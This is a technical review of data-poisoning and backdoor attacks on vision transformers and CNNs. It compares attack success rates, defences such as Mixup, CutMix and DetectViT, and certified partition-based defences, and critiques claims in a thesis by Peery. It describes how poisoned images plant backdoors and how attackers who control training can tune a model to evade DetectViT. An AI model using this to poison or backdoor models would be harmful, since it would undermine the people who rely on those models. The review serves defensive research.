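### Peery's claim of natural robustness

Peery writes that DeiT's standard training and its architecture are both "unusually robust" against Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack. His preliminary experiments don't support the claim about the architecture.

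| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images altered | 50 (0.1%) | 500 (1%) |
| Share of one class | 10% | 10% |
| Augmentation in training | Heavy, including blends of images | Light (mirroring and cropping) |
| Result | Failed | Succeeded in 8 of 8 runs |

The attack on CIFAR-100 had a tenth as many poisoned images, ten times as many classes and much heavier augmentation. Any of these differences could explain the failure, and Peery did not change them one at a time. He later found that blending training images works as a defence, which makes augmentation a strong candidate. The claim about standard training may therefore be correct, but the same training might protect a CNN just as well.

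Peery also ran no CNN under the same conditions. The closest results come from studies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues succeeded about 90% of the time with 1% of the images and half of Peery's ε. Xu and colleagues altered 0.1% of the images to target dogs that clean models reliably recognised, and succeeded 26% of the time. At that rate, about three attempts in four would fail, so Peery's one failure with 0.1% of the images is weak evidence that transformers are harder to poison. His eight successes all involved one dog, so they don't show that transformers are easier to poison either.

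### The same backdoors in CNNs and transformers

Subramanya and colleagues tested the same three backdoor attacks on several model designs, using 600 poisoned ImageNet images for each pair of classes. ResMLP divides images into patches but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention.

| Model | Patches | Self-attention | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
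| VGG16 | No | No | 63.00% | 55.00% | 12.80% | 43.60% |
| ResNet-50 | No | No | 52.40% | 34.80% | 32.22% | 39.80% |
| ViT-Base | Yes | Yes | 69.60% | 61.40% | 41.80% | 57.60% |
| ResMLP | Yes | No | 27.00% | 23.20% | 27.80% | 26.00% |

ViT-Base was the most vulnerable of these models and ResMLP the least, although both use patches. Subramanya and colleagues also replaced the attention layers of a ViT-Small with ResMLP's mixing layers and trained the new network from scratch on ImageNet. Average attack success fell from 50.86% to 37.40%, which again suggests that attention matters more than the patches. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%, so some of the drop in attack success may have come from the new network being a weaker classifier.

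These experiments compare the features of finished networks, because the victim trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. For one image, the gradient of that layer's weights is

(p − y) f(x)ᵀ

where p is the list of predicted probabilities, y is the label written as a list of zeros with a single 1, and f(x) is the list of features from the frozen part of the network. The architecture affects this gradient only through f(x), and the poison cannot change how the network computes f. The results show how strongly existing features respond to a trigger. They don't show how the attention layers would change if the victim fine-tuned the whole model.

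Yuan and colleagues did fine-tune whole models, for one pass through ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. How the two designs ranked depended on the trigger.

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square filling one patch | 91.53% | 94.08% | 96.29% | 96.30% |
| White square across four patches | 92.43% | 94.58% | 91.07% | 94.04% |
| Picture blended in at 2% opacity | 94.83% | 94.73% | 21.21% | 21.64% |
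| Picture blended in at 4% opacity | 99.22% | 99.89% | 91.48% | 94.81% |

The transformers were slightly more vulnerable when the square filled one patch and slightly less so when it covered parts of four. The difference was by far the largest for the faintest blended picture, which worked on both CNNs and mostly failed on the transformers. But transformers don't resist every distributed trigger, since WaNet worked better on ViT-Base than on either CNN in the previous table.

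Karayalçin and colleagues cite BackdoorBench, which covers more attacks, mainly to show that defences that work well on CNNs are much less effective on vision transformers. They left out one attack, which hides its trigger in the low frequencies of an image, because it never succeeded more than 5% of the time on the transformers available in the benchmark. A transformer that resists one attack can therefore still be hard to repair after a different one.

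How much a poisoning attack lowers overall accuracy depends heavily on how much of the network the victim trains. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only a new final layer. By adding poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set, they lowered accuracy by 29.54 percentage points when the victim reused the pretraining dataset and by 39.35 points on a new dataset.

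Those poisoned images looked like meaningless noise. When Lu and colleagues required them to resemble real pictures, the losses shrank to 2.50 and 4.40 points. An established attack that makes small changes to every training image was also much less effective on frozen networks. These figures are for frozen networks in general and do not compare transformers with CNNs. But people often freeze pretrained transformers, and an experimenter who compared a frozen transformer with a fully trained CNN could easily mistake the effect of freezing for natural robustness.

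### Patch size and alignment with the grid

The patch grid gives the position of a mark an importance that it does not have in a CNN. If a square mark w pixels wide lands at a random position on a grid of patches s pixels wide, and does not run off the edge of the image, it touches on average

(1 + (w − 1)/s)²

patches. For a 16-pixel mark, that is about 3.8 patches when the patches are 16 pixels wide and 2.2 when they are 32 pixels wide. Larger patches mean that the mark affects fewer tokens, but it also fills less of each one. With 16-pixel patches, the mark lines up exactly in only one of 256 positions.

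A transformer multiplies each pixel by a weight that depends on the pixel's place within its patch. Moving a mark by exactly one patch leaves the linear projection unchanged and changes only the position embedding. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues' trigger also worked in neighbouring patches. Moving the mark by one pixel pairs each of its pixels with a different weight.

Gu and colleagues measured the difference on trained models. When they moved an adversarial patch sideways by 16 pixels, it fooled DeiT-Ti 29.15% of the time, compared with 2.54% after a move of one pixel. For DeiT-S, the figures were 8.43% and 0.27%. Even the 16-pixel move, which kept the adversarial patch aligned with the model's patch grid, removed most of the attack's original effect.

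*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes exact alignment as a requirement that adversarial patches for CNNs do not have. Gu and colleagues' results support only part of this. Like patches for transformers, their ResNet-50 patches designed for one exact position stopped working after a shift of one pixel, with a success rate of 0.06%. Patches placed at random, without regard to the grid, still fooled DeiT-S 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% when aligned, so an attacker does not need alignment to fool a transformer.

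Joshi and colleagues varied the size of the altered area instead. With five altered areas per image, the transformers did as well as the CNNs or better when each area was smaller than a 16-pixel patch, but fell behind as the areas approached that size. The team also trained versions of Swin with different amounts of overlap between neighbouring tokens. Some overlap seems to help. Under attack with 16-pixel patches, accuracy rose from 33.52% with no overlap to 42.49% with two pixels of overlap, then fell to 38.07% with three.

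There is less evidence about poisoning. Yuan and colleagues compared aligned and misaligned squares only when 10% of ImageNet was poisoned, and alignment might matter more with fewer poisoned images. Peery always used 16-pixel patches, so his experiments can't show whether larger or smaller patches would make a targeted attack easier.

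## Which defences work against poisoned images and patches?

Peery tested one defence against targeted poisoning of a vision transformer, blending training images together. It stopped the attack, but only in a handful of runs. Most other defences for transformers look for a trigger in the images given to a trained model. They catch most conspicuous patches, but they can't stop a targeted attack like the one on the dog photograph, because such an attack doesn't alter the test image.

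### Mixing training images

Mixup and CutMix are standard ways of getting more variety out of a training set, and Touvron and colleagues recommend both for DeiT. Each combines two images, x₁ and x₂, and their labels, y₁ and y₂, written as lists with a 1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere. Mixup draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and superimposes the images:

x′ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y′ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

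CutMix combines the labels in the same way but pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other:

x′ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

The mask M is 0 inside a randomly placed rectangle and 1 outside it. The rectangle's sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image unless part of it falls outside the edge.

Suppose x₁ is an image of a frog to which an attacker has added noise δ. Under Mixup, the blend contains only λδ, so with λ = 0.5 a change of 32 shrinks to 16. The attacker also chose δ for its effect on the gradient of this image with the label "frog". The victim instead computes the gradient of a frog blended with, say, a truck, with a label that is half of each, and δ may push that gradient in a different direction. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, the other image in the blend is clean about 99% of the time, and the attacker can't know which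 image it will be.

CutMix removes part of the noise from the frog image and leaves the rest at full strength, much as a tighter patch limit would. That should weaken a patch-limited attack in particular, since Peery's attacks with random images mostly failed once the noise covered only half of each image. But Peery tested mixing only against attacks without a patch limit.

### Results on CNNs

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested both Mixup and CutMix against training-time attacks on a CNN, three years before Peery's thesis. Peery is therefore wrong to write in his introduction that he is the first to evaluate Mixup against such attacks. Elsewhere in the thesis he limits the claim to vision transformers, which may be correct.

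Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with gradient matching, altering 1% of the images with ε = 16. They averaged 20 runs, each with a new target image and false class. In the "adapted" column, the attacker computed the noise on a model trained with the same defence.

| Training method | Attack success, not adapted | Attack success, adapted | Clean accuracy |
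|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and cropping only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Noise added to gradients | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

MaxUp with cutout makes four copies of each image with random areas blacked out and trains on the copy with the highest loss. It held up best against an adapted attacker, but it lowered clean accuracy by six percentage points. The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds for ordinary Mixup and CutMix, which lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but stopped far fewer attacks. CutMix appears to work better against an adapted attacker, who succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, than against an unadapted one, who succeeded in 15, but this difference could be chance.

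Borgnia and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack works by "gerrymandering" the boundary between classes, so that a small pocket around the target falls on the wrong side. Mixup trains the model to change its prediction gradually between training images, which makes such pockets less likely.

CutMix works much better against patch backdoors. In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) pasted a random 4-by-4-pixel square onto correctly labelled images of one CIFAR-10 class, then tested whether the square made the model classify images of another class as the first. They again used ResNet-18 and averaged 20 runs.

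| Training method | Attack success, 10% of the class poisoned | Attack success, whole class poisoned | Clean accuracy, whole class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

When every image of the class carries the square, every Mixup blend that includes the class contains at least a faint copy of the square, so it remains a reliable clue. CutMix often produces pieces of the class without the square, so the model has to learn what the objects look like. That also explains why clean accuracy recovered. The 2020 experiment found a smaller effect, a fall from 100% to 36%, but averaged only four runs.

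CutMix also reduced the hidden-trigger attack's success rate from 60% to 10%. In *DP-InstaHide*, filters that delete training images with unusual internal features did much worse than four-image Mixup. Gradient matching still succeeded 95% of the time after one such filter (Spectral Signatures) and 30% after another (Activation Clustering), compared with 5% under Mixup.

GAS itself might work as a filter, since Peery expects the images it selects to stand out to a victim who computes the same scores. He didn't test this. Because GAS measures influence on one prediction, the victim would also have to guess which test image the attacker is targeting.

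### Peery's eight runs with mixing

For the transformer test, Peery repeated the attacks on the dog photograph with 50 frog images (0.1% of the training set) and no patch limit. This time the victim applied either Mixup or CutMix, with equal probability, to every batch of training images. The attacker adapted to this defence by computing the noise on a clean model trained the same way. The table compares the attacker's average losses with those from the earlier runs.

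| How the attacker chose the images | Without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.652 | 4.442 |
| Gradient size | 3.047 | 3.789 |
| GAS | 0.197 | 3.130 |

Only GAS without mixing produced successful attacks, and it did so in all three runs. With mixing, GAS failed in both runs that finished before Peery's computing time ran out. The figures in the last row correspond to probabilities of about 82% and 4% for "frog". But if mixing made no difference and three of these five runs would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would put both failures in the mixing group one time in ten.

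The loss in the first row fell by almost half, probably because Peery switched on label smoothing together with the mixing, rather than because mixing helped the attacker. Smoothing gives every class, including the wrong ones, a small share of each label, so the model was probably just less certain about everything. Peery writes that each class received at least 0.1, which can't be right for ten classes because every label would then be identical. He probably spread a total of 0.1 over the ten classes, or 0.01 each. An unpoisoned model that reproduced such labels perfectly would give each wrong class a probability of 1%, for a loss of about 4.6. The random attack's loss of 4.442 is close to that, and the attack failed in all three runs with mixing and all three without.

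This makes the losses in the two columns hard to compare, so the count of successful runs is the better measure. It also makes it unclear how much Mixup, CutMix and smoothing each contributed to the protection.

Peery recommends mixing for security-critical systems. This precaution adds little work, since the standard DeiT recipe already includes it. The CNN results suggest that mixing would not be enough against a larger poisoning budget: an adapted attacker with 1% of the images still beat two-image Mixup in 72% of runs. Nobody appears to have repeated that test on a transformer.

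### Dropping and shuffling patches

In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who supplies poisoned images with false labels but can't alter the training process or the finished model. Their defence perturbs each incoming image several times and counts how often the predicted class changes.

In one kind of trial, the defender deletes random patches. A vision transformer can usually still classify a clean image, and on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs its accuracy fell only slightly even with almost half of the image deleted. Deletion disrupts a local trigger more easily, so a prediction that changes often is suspicious. In the other kind of trial, the defender shuffles the patches. The model then misclassifies most clean images, but a trigger spread over the whole image still works, so a prediction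 that hardly ever changes is suspicious.

The defender sets both thresholds using fewer than 1,000 clean images. The defender flags an image if dropping patches changes its prediction more often than for 90% of clean images, or if shuffling patches changes its prediction less often than for 90% of them. The table shows the results for the original ViT with BadNets and with ReFool, an attack that blends a reflection into the whole image.

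| Dataset | BadNets images detected | False alarms | ReFool images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.08% | 0.52% | 90.00% | 16.80% |
| Traffic signs | 94.89% | 1.22% | 84.10% | 4.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.80% | 35.25% | 90.90% | 12.30% |

Doan and colleagues state that the method raises false alarms on transformers less than 3% of the time, but their own result for Tiny ImageNet is more than ten times that. The thresholds also imply a rate above 3%, because each of the two rules allows about 10% of clean images to raise an alarm, and together they allow up to 20%.

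*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later retested the method against eight attacks on transformers and found roughly the same false-alarm rate, with between 17% and 27% of clean images flagged. The method detected about 90% of images with the BadViT trigger. Against Label-Consistent, a backdoor whose poisoned images keep their correct labels, it detected none and still flagged 20% of clean images.

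The method can also clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a model on poisoned data for 50 passes, used it to find and delete suspicious images, then trained again on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of a patch attack on ViT fell from 98.47% to 10.01%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy did not change on CIFAR-10 and fell by about one percent on Tiny ImageNet. They report this result only for a patch attack with false labels. The filter might also remove images with the faint noise of a targeted attack, but they didn't test this.

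### Blocking the patch with the most attention

Because the transformer tends to attend to a trigger, the defender can also use attention to find it. Subramanya and colleagues compute a version of attention rollout that accounts for the predicted class, cover the most influential area with a black square and classify the image again. This takes one gradient computation and one extra pass through the network per image. The defender needs no clean data and only has to know the trigger's rough size.

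They tested it on the clean-label hidden-trigger attack.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.40% | 16.40% | 79.04% | 76.94% |
| CaiT | 81.60% | 31.00% | 81.72% | 74.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.80% | 37.20% | 73.94% | 63.53% |

On ResNet-50, a CNN, the defence lowered accuracy by ten points and did not stop the attack, because the equivalent map for CNNs did not locate the trigger. It worked well on the transformers, although it lowered CaiT's accuracy by more than seven points, which is a large loss. The square worked best at the trigger's size, 30 pixels a side, but every size from 10 to 70 pixels reduced the attack's success.

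A model can be trained to handle images with the blocked area missing. When Subramanya and colleagues also removed the most influential tokens from training images, attack success on ViT-Base was 42% before blocking and 8% after. Because the victim trained only the last layer, the poison did not change the layers that produce the attention maps. A victim who fine-tunes the whole network might get less reliable maps.

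Blocking one area of an image does little against a trigger that isn't confined to one area. The warping attack WaNet succeeded 41.8% of the time without the defence, 39.6% when the square covered a random area and 36.0% when it covered the most influential area. A trigger copied into several patches, as in PASTA, or one that barely changes the attention map, as in AIBA, poses a similar problem.

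### Comparing attention heads

DetectViT is meant for users who download a model that someone else trained. Huang and colleagues base it on the observation that, on a clean image, the attention heads of a layer attend to different areas and spread their attention to a similar degree. A conspicuous patch makes nearly all of the heads attend to the same place. A faint pattern over the whole image makes some heads concentrate on a few patches and others spread their attention almost everywhere.

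For head h in one layer, let a_h be the list of attention weights from the class token to the P patches, scaled to add up to 1. The overlap between heads is the average of

(a_h · a_g) / (‖a_h‖ ‖a_g‖)

over all pairs of heads h and g. It is 1 when all heads look at the same patches in the same proportions. How widely one head spreads its attention is given by its entropy,

H_h = −Σ_i a_{h,i} log a_{h,i}

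which is 0 when the head looks at a single patch and about 5.3 when it looks equally at 196. The unevenness score is the variance of H_h over the heads. For both scores, DetectViT keeps the highest value found in any layer. It flags an image if either score lies more than three standard deviations above the average for a small set of clean images, by default 128 photographs from a nature dataset unrelated to the model's task.

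| Attack | Trigger | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One optimised patch | 100% | 1.58% |
| TrojViT | Several optimised patches | 90.80% | 5.94% |
| BadCLIP | Square in the centre | 100% | 0.17% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 96.00% | 3.00% |
| Label-Consistent | Trigger learned from correctly labelled images | 94.00% | 6.52% |
| Low-Frequency | Faint pattern in the image's low frequencies | 93.40% | 7.11% |

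Neither score would be enough alone, since overlap detected none of the BadVision images and unevenness detected only 44.20% of the TrojViT images. Together they outperformed all the methods Huang and colleagues compared them with on these attacks, except that two methods, one of them patch dropping and shuffling, caught every Low-Frequency image but raised more false alarms.

DetectViT adds almost no computation, because the model calculates the attention weights anyway. On one graphics card, it took 0.012 to 0.023 seconds per image, most of it spent on ordinary classification. Patch dropping and shuffling took about 50 times as long on the same models.

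False alarms may matter more in practice. If the scores followed a bell curve and the clean sample resembled the user's own images, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag well under 1% of clean images. With 128 food photographs as the sample, the false-alarm rate was 9.39% for BadViT and 11.81% for TrojViT. Huang and colleagues put the trigger into 5% of the test images. If only one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, even a false-alarm rate of 1.58% would mean about 158 false alarms for each image with a trigger.

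An attacker who controls training can try to keep both scores normal. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for abnormal scores to the attacker's training objective, and concluded that no attacker can keep the scores normal without destroying the attack. The results for BadViT support this conclusion. With both scores penalised, DetectViT still caught every triggered image, and the model's clean accuracy fell from 83.04% to 40.66%, a drop any user would notice.

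When the BadVision attacker penalised unevenness, the success rate fell from 99% to 35%, but DetectViT no longer detected any triggered images, and clean performance hardly changed. The share of triggered images that fooled the model undetected therefore rose from at most 4% to 35%. BadCLIP followed the same pattern when the attacker penalised both scores, with a success rate of about 15% and almost no detections. An attacker who wants to avoid detection would prefer these weaker versions.

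These penalties require control over training. The attackers in AIBA and PASTA have that control, but Huang and colleagues tested neither attack. DetectViT also needs a class token, which some transformers don't have, and it can't detect a backdoor whose trigger is an unusual but natural kind of picture.

### Defences that ignore attention

Most backdoor defences predate the vision transformer or make no use of its structure, which fits their weak results on transformers in BackdoorBench. The detectors that Huang and colleagues ran for comparison also did poorly. TeCo, which blurs and otherwise degrades an image and compares the resulting predictions, caught 77.95% of BadViT images but flagged 61.86% of clean ones. Against TrojViT it caught 55.00% and flagged 51.76% of clean images, little better than chance. Scale-Up, which multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and compares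 the predictions, flagged between 31% and 65% of clean images across BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP.

The transformer architecture does not always explain why a defence fails. Subramanya and colleagues tested STRIP, which blends the incoming image with 100 clean ones and treats unusually stable predictions as a sign of a trigger. On ImageNet, the scores of clean and triggered images overlapped for ResNet as well, so the large number of classes may be part of the problem. Huang and colleagues ran no CNNs, so their results don't measure how much worse the same detectors do on transformers than on CNNs.

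### Which defence fits which attacker

The table shows the main results by type of attack. "Untested" means none of the studies above reports a result. Percentages with an arrow are attack success rates before and after the defence, and the other percentages are the shares of triggered images detected.

| Defence | Targeted attack with correct labels | Patch trigger with false labels | Backdoor with correct labels | Trigger over the whole image | Attacker who trains the model to evade the defence |
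|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | CNN: 90% → 45% (Mixup) or 75% (CutMix). Transformer: 3 of 3 runs → 0 of 2 | Untested | CNN only: 98.3% → 14.1% (CutMix) | Untested | Untested |
| Dropping and shuffling patches | No trigger to find; untested as a training filter | 90% to 96% | 0% | 67% to 91% (ReFool) | Untested |
| Blocking the most influential area | No trigger to find | Untested | 61.4% → 16.4% | 41.8% → 36.0% | Untested |
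| DetectViT | No trigger to find | 100% (BadViT) | 94% | 93% to 99% | 0% to 100%, depending on the attack |

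## What can be guaranteed against a limited number of images or patches?

A certificate is a proof that a prediction can't change while the attacker stays within a stated budget. Experiments can only show that a defence stopped the attacks someone tried, and a better attack might still succeed. Two closely related methods give certificates for poisoned training data, one for a limited number of altered images and the other for a limited number of altered positions within the image. Both train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

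### Splitting the training images

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training images into G non-overlapping groups, train one model on each group and predict the class with the most votes. An image's group number is the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by G, so it doesn't depend on the other images. Inserting or deleting one image therefore changes only one group and at most one vote.

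In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the rival has v₂, the prediction can't change under

ρ = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The term t accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. It is 1 if the rival has the lower number and 0 if the winner does.

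Suppose 250 models vote on a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 150 votes for "dog", 60 for "frog" and 40 for other classes. After 45 insertions or deletions, the worst possible result is 105 votes each for "dog" and "frog". Ties go to the class with the lower number, and CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so "dog" still wins and the certificate is 45. If "frog" had led "dog" by the same margin, the certificate would be 44.

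Altering an image counts as two of these changes, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version that may land in another group. With either certificate, the prediction therefore withstands 22 altered images. If the defender instead assigned images to groups by something the attacker can't change, such as the image's web address, each altered image would affect only one vote, and the "dog" prediction would withstand 45.

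The certificate holds however the attacker changes an image, for any ε and any number of patches, and even if the attacker also falsifies labels. It therefore covers everything Peery's attacker could do with the same number of images. The defender can compute ρ from the poisoned dataset, without a clean copy, because the proof works from any starting dataset. If the attacker made no more than ρ changes, training on the clean data would have led to the same prediction.

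But each certificate applies to one input, so the certificate for a clean photograph doesn't cover the same photograph with a backdoor trigger added.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the ensemble is guaranteed to classify at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions tolerated |
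|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

A vote among G models can tolerate at most G/2 changes, so a large certificate requires many groups. But with more groups, each model trains on fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the models lose so much accuracy that going from 50 groups to 250 lowers the typical certificate. With 1,000 groups, the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images.

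The guarantee lowers accuracy considerably on photographs. The best CIFAR-10 ensemble was right on 70.16% of test images, while Borgnia and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 reached 92.08%. For half of the test images, the ensemble's prediction is guaranteed to withstand nine insertions or deletions of training images, or four altered ones. Peery's smallest successful attack altered 50 images, which equals 100 insertions or deletions, and an ensemble with 50 groups can certify against at most 25.

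### Reusing each image in several models

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets somewhat larger certificates from the same data. It splits the training set into G × d small groups and trains G × d models, giving each group to d of them. Each model still trains on about 1/G of the images.

One poisoned image now reaches d models, but that is the same share of the vote as before. The gain comes from looking at how those d models vote. If some already vote for the rival, the attacker has nothing to gain from them. For a poisoned image in small group j, the largest possible loss in the winner's lead is

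(1 + a_j − b_j) / G

as a share of all votes, where a_j is the share of the d models that vote for the winner and b_j the share that vote for the rival. Suppose 16 models use the group, and ten of them vote for "dog" and three for "frog". The loss is then (1 + 10/16 − 3/16)/G, or about 1.44/G. Deep Partition Aggregation has to assume 2/G. To certify a prediction, the defender adds up the largest such losses, one for each permitted change, and checks that the lead is big enough against every rival. The same rule for ties applies.

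On CIFAR-10 with G = 50, Wang and colleagues raised the share of test images certified against ten insertions or deletions from 46.44% to 50.31%. Clean accuracy barely changed, but they had to train 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain on traffic signs was 4.77 percentage points.

With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation certified 13.55% of test images against 50 insertions or deletions, and Finite Aggregation certified 15.79%. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this guarantee covers 25 altered images, half of Peery's smallest successful budget.

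These figures assume that the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. A single poisoned training set may not cause errors on all the vulnerable images at once, so accuracy under one attack can be higher. For a single insertion or deletion, with 50 groups on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.85% of images individually and an accuracy of at least 68.79% under any one attack. The gap may be wider for larger attacks, but calculating it soon requires too much computation.

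### Splitting the patches

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) propose Feature Partition Aggregation, which divides the pixel positions among several models. Each model trains on every image but receives only the pixels at its own positions, both in training and in use. In one of their examples, the attacker controls one sensor in a network and can falsify one value in every training example. A certificate for a limited number of training examples is useless there, because the attacker can alter all of them.

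Hammoudeh and Lowd treated each pixel as a separate position, but the proof allows any division, so a defender of a vision transformer could use whole patches. The 196 patches of a 224-pixel photograph make 28 groups of seven. An attacker who alters one patch position, in any number of training images and in the test image too, reaches only one of the 28 models. The number of altered positions that a prediction tolerates is then

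r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋

with the same meaning for v₁, v₂ and t. If 18 models vote for "dog", six for "frog" and four for other classes, six altered positions can at worst produce a tie at 12 votes. "Dog" has the lower number and wins, so r = 6. With the class numbers reversed, r = 5.

The attacker could alter those six positions in all 50,000 training images without changing the prediction. The guarantee also covers backdoors, since a patch altered in both the training images and the test image counts only once.

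### Fixed and varying positions

Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the training set as a table with one row per image and one column per position, and their certificate limits the number of columns in which the attacker changes anything. In the notation of the patch masks, this is the number of patches in the union of all the masks, including any changes to the test image. The patch budget k instead limits the size of each mask separately.

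An attacker who chooses different patches in each image can therefore exceed the certificate's limit with very few changes. For the photograph with r = 6, altering one patch in each of seven images is enough if the seven patches are in different places.

| Patches altered | k | Training images altered | Positions altered in total | Covered when r = 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top left patch in every image | 1 | 50,000 | 1 | Yes |
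| The same six patches in every image | 6 | 50,000 | 6 | Yes |
| One patch, in a different place in each image | 1 | 7 | 7 | No |
| Eight patches, chosen separately in each image | 8 | 500 | Up to 196 | No |

The method suits a backdoor with a fixed trigger. If Yuan and colleagues' clean-label BadViT trigger always fills the same patch, it cannot change any prediction with r of at least 1, however many images carry it. A trigger that alternates between nine positions, like the one in PASTA, requires r of at least 9. AIBA picks 24 patches separately in each image, so it would soon alter nearly every patch position. The attackers in PASTA and AIBA also control training, so they could leave out the vote.

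Peery's main attack chose patches separately in each image, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Nor does the guarantee cover the version with shared positions when it alters three quarters of the image, as most of the successful attacks with random frogs did. A majority vote can't tolerate changes to more than half of its voters, so dividing the patches differently wouldn't help.

The basic method is also vulnerable to false labels. Every model uses every label, so one false label could in theory change all the votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe two fixes. The defender can give each model only some of the training images, or all the images but only some of the labels. The same formula then covers altered positions and changed labels together, with each counting as one. Both fixes leave the models with less to learn from.

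None of these methods gives a larger certificate, for images or for positions, when the attacker faces both limits at once, as in Peery's threat model. In principle, a defender could split the data by image and by patch, and train a model for every pair of an image group and a patch group. If each image's group depended on its web address, altering k patches in each of n images would affect at most n × k models, wherever the patches were. With 50 image groups and 28 patch groups, there would be 1,400 models, which could tolerate up to 700 altered patches if all the models agreed. They probably wouldn't, because each would be trained on only seven patches from each of 1,000 images.

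### Certified results for altered pixels

On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd's best ensemble classified 62.4% of test images correctly, and its predictions for half of all test images were guaranteed to withstand changes at up to 13 of the 1,024 pixel positions. Another setting was 75.0% accurate, with a median guarantee of ten pixels. On MNIST, the best median guarantee was 12 pixels, with 87.2% accuracy.

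Part of this comes from a second round of voting, in which each model votes for whichever of the first round's top two classes it scored higher. Models that first voted for another class now count too, so the winner often has a larger lead. To change the prediction, an attacker must either push the winner out of the top two or overturn the second round, and whichever requires the smaller attack determines the certificate. On CIFAR-10, this raised the typical certificate from 11 pixels to 13 without retraining.

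With 180 models, 40.95% of test images were correctly classified and safe against changes at any 25 positions. Since the attacker may alter those positions in every image, this guarantee covers up to 1.25 million altered training pixels. BagCert, a defence that covers only altered test images, certified 59.95% against a 5-by-5-pixel square. Protecting the training data as well therefore lowered the certified share by about 19 percentage points in that comparison, though Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee also holds when the 25 pixels are scattered.

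A certificate for pixels guarantees little against changes to whole patches. A 16-by-16-pixel patch has 256 positions, and an ensemble of 180 models can tolerate changes to at most 90. Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each model's pixels evenly across the picture, so a single altered patch would reach nearly every model. Compared with random positions, this even spread raised the share of certified CIFAR-10 images by up to 15.6 percentage points, probably because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. Giving each model whole patches instead would lose some of that benefit, but nobody has measured how much.

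A limit on the size of pixel changes has so far produced much weaker guarantees. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare their method with RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues that adds random noise to the training images. RAB limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes across the training set, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and its largest reported limit on CIFAR-10 was 3. One 16-by-16-pixel patch in a single image, with every value changed by Peery's ε of 32, already comes to

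(32/255) × √768 ≈ 3.5

### What changes with a transformer

The image experiments in all three papers used small CNNs. The proofs don't depend on the architecture, but they assume that each model is independent of the data in the other groups. The usual ways of training a vision transformer can violate this assumption.

Transformers trained from scratch need far more than the 200 to 1,000 images in a CIFAR-10 group, so a defender would have to start every model from the same pretrained weights. The proof still holds if the attacker had no influence on the pretraining data, because the weights are then a fixed part of the training procedure. If the attacker also poisoned the pretraining data, a single change to it could affect every vote.

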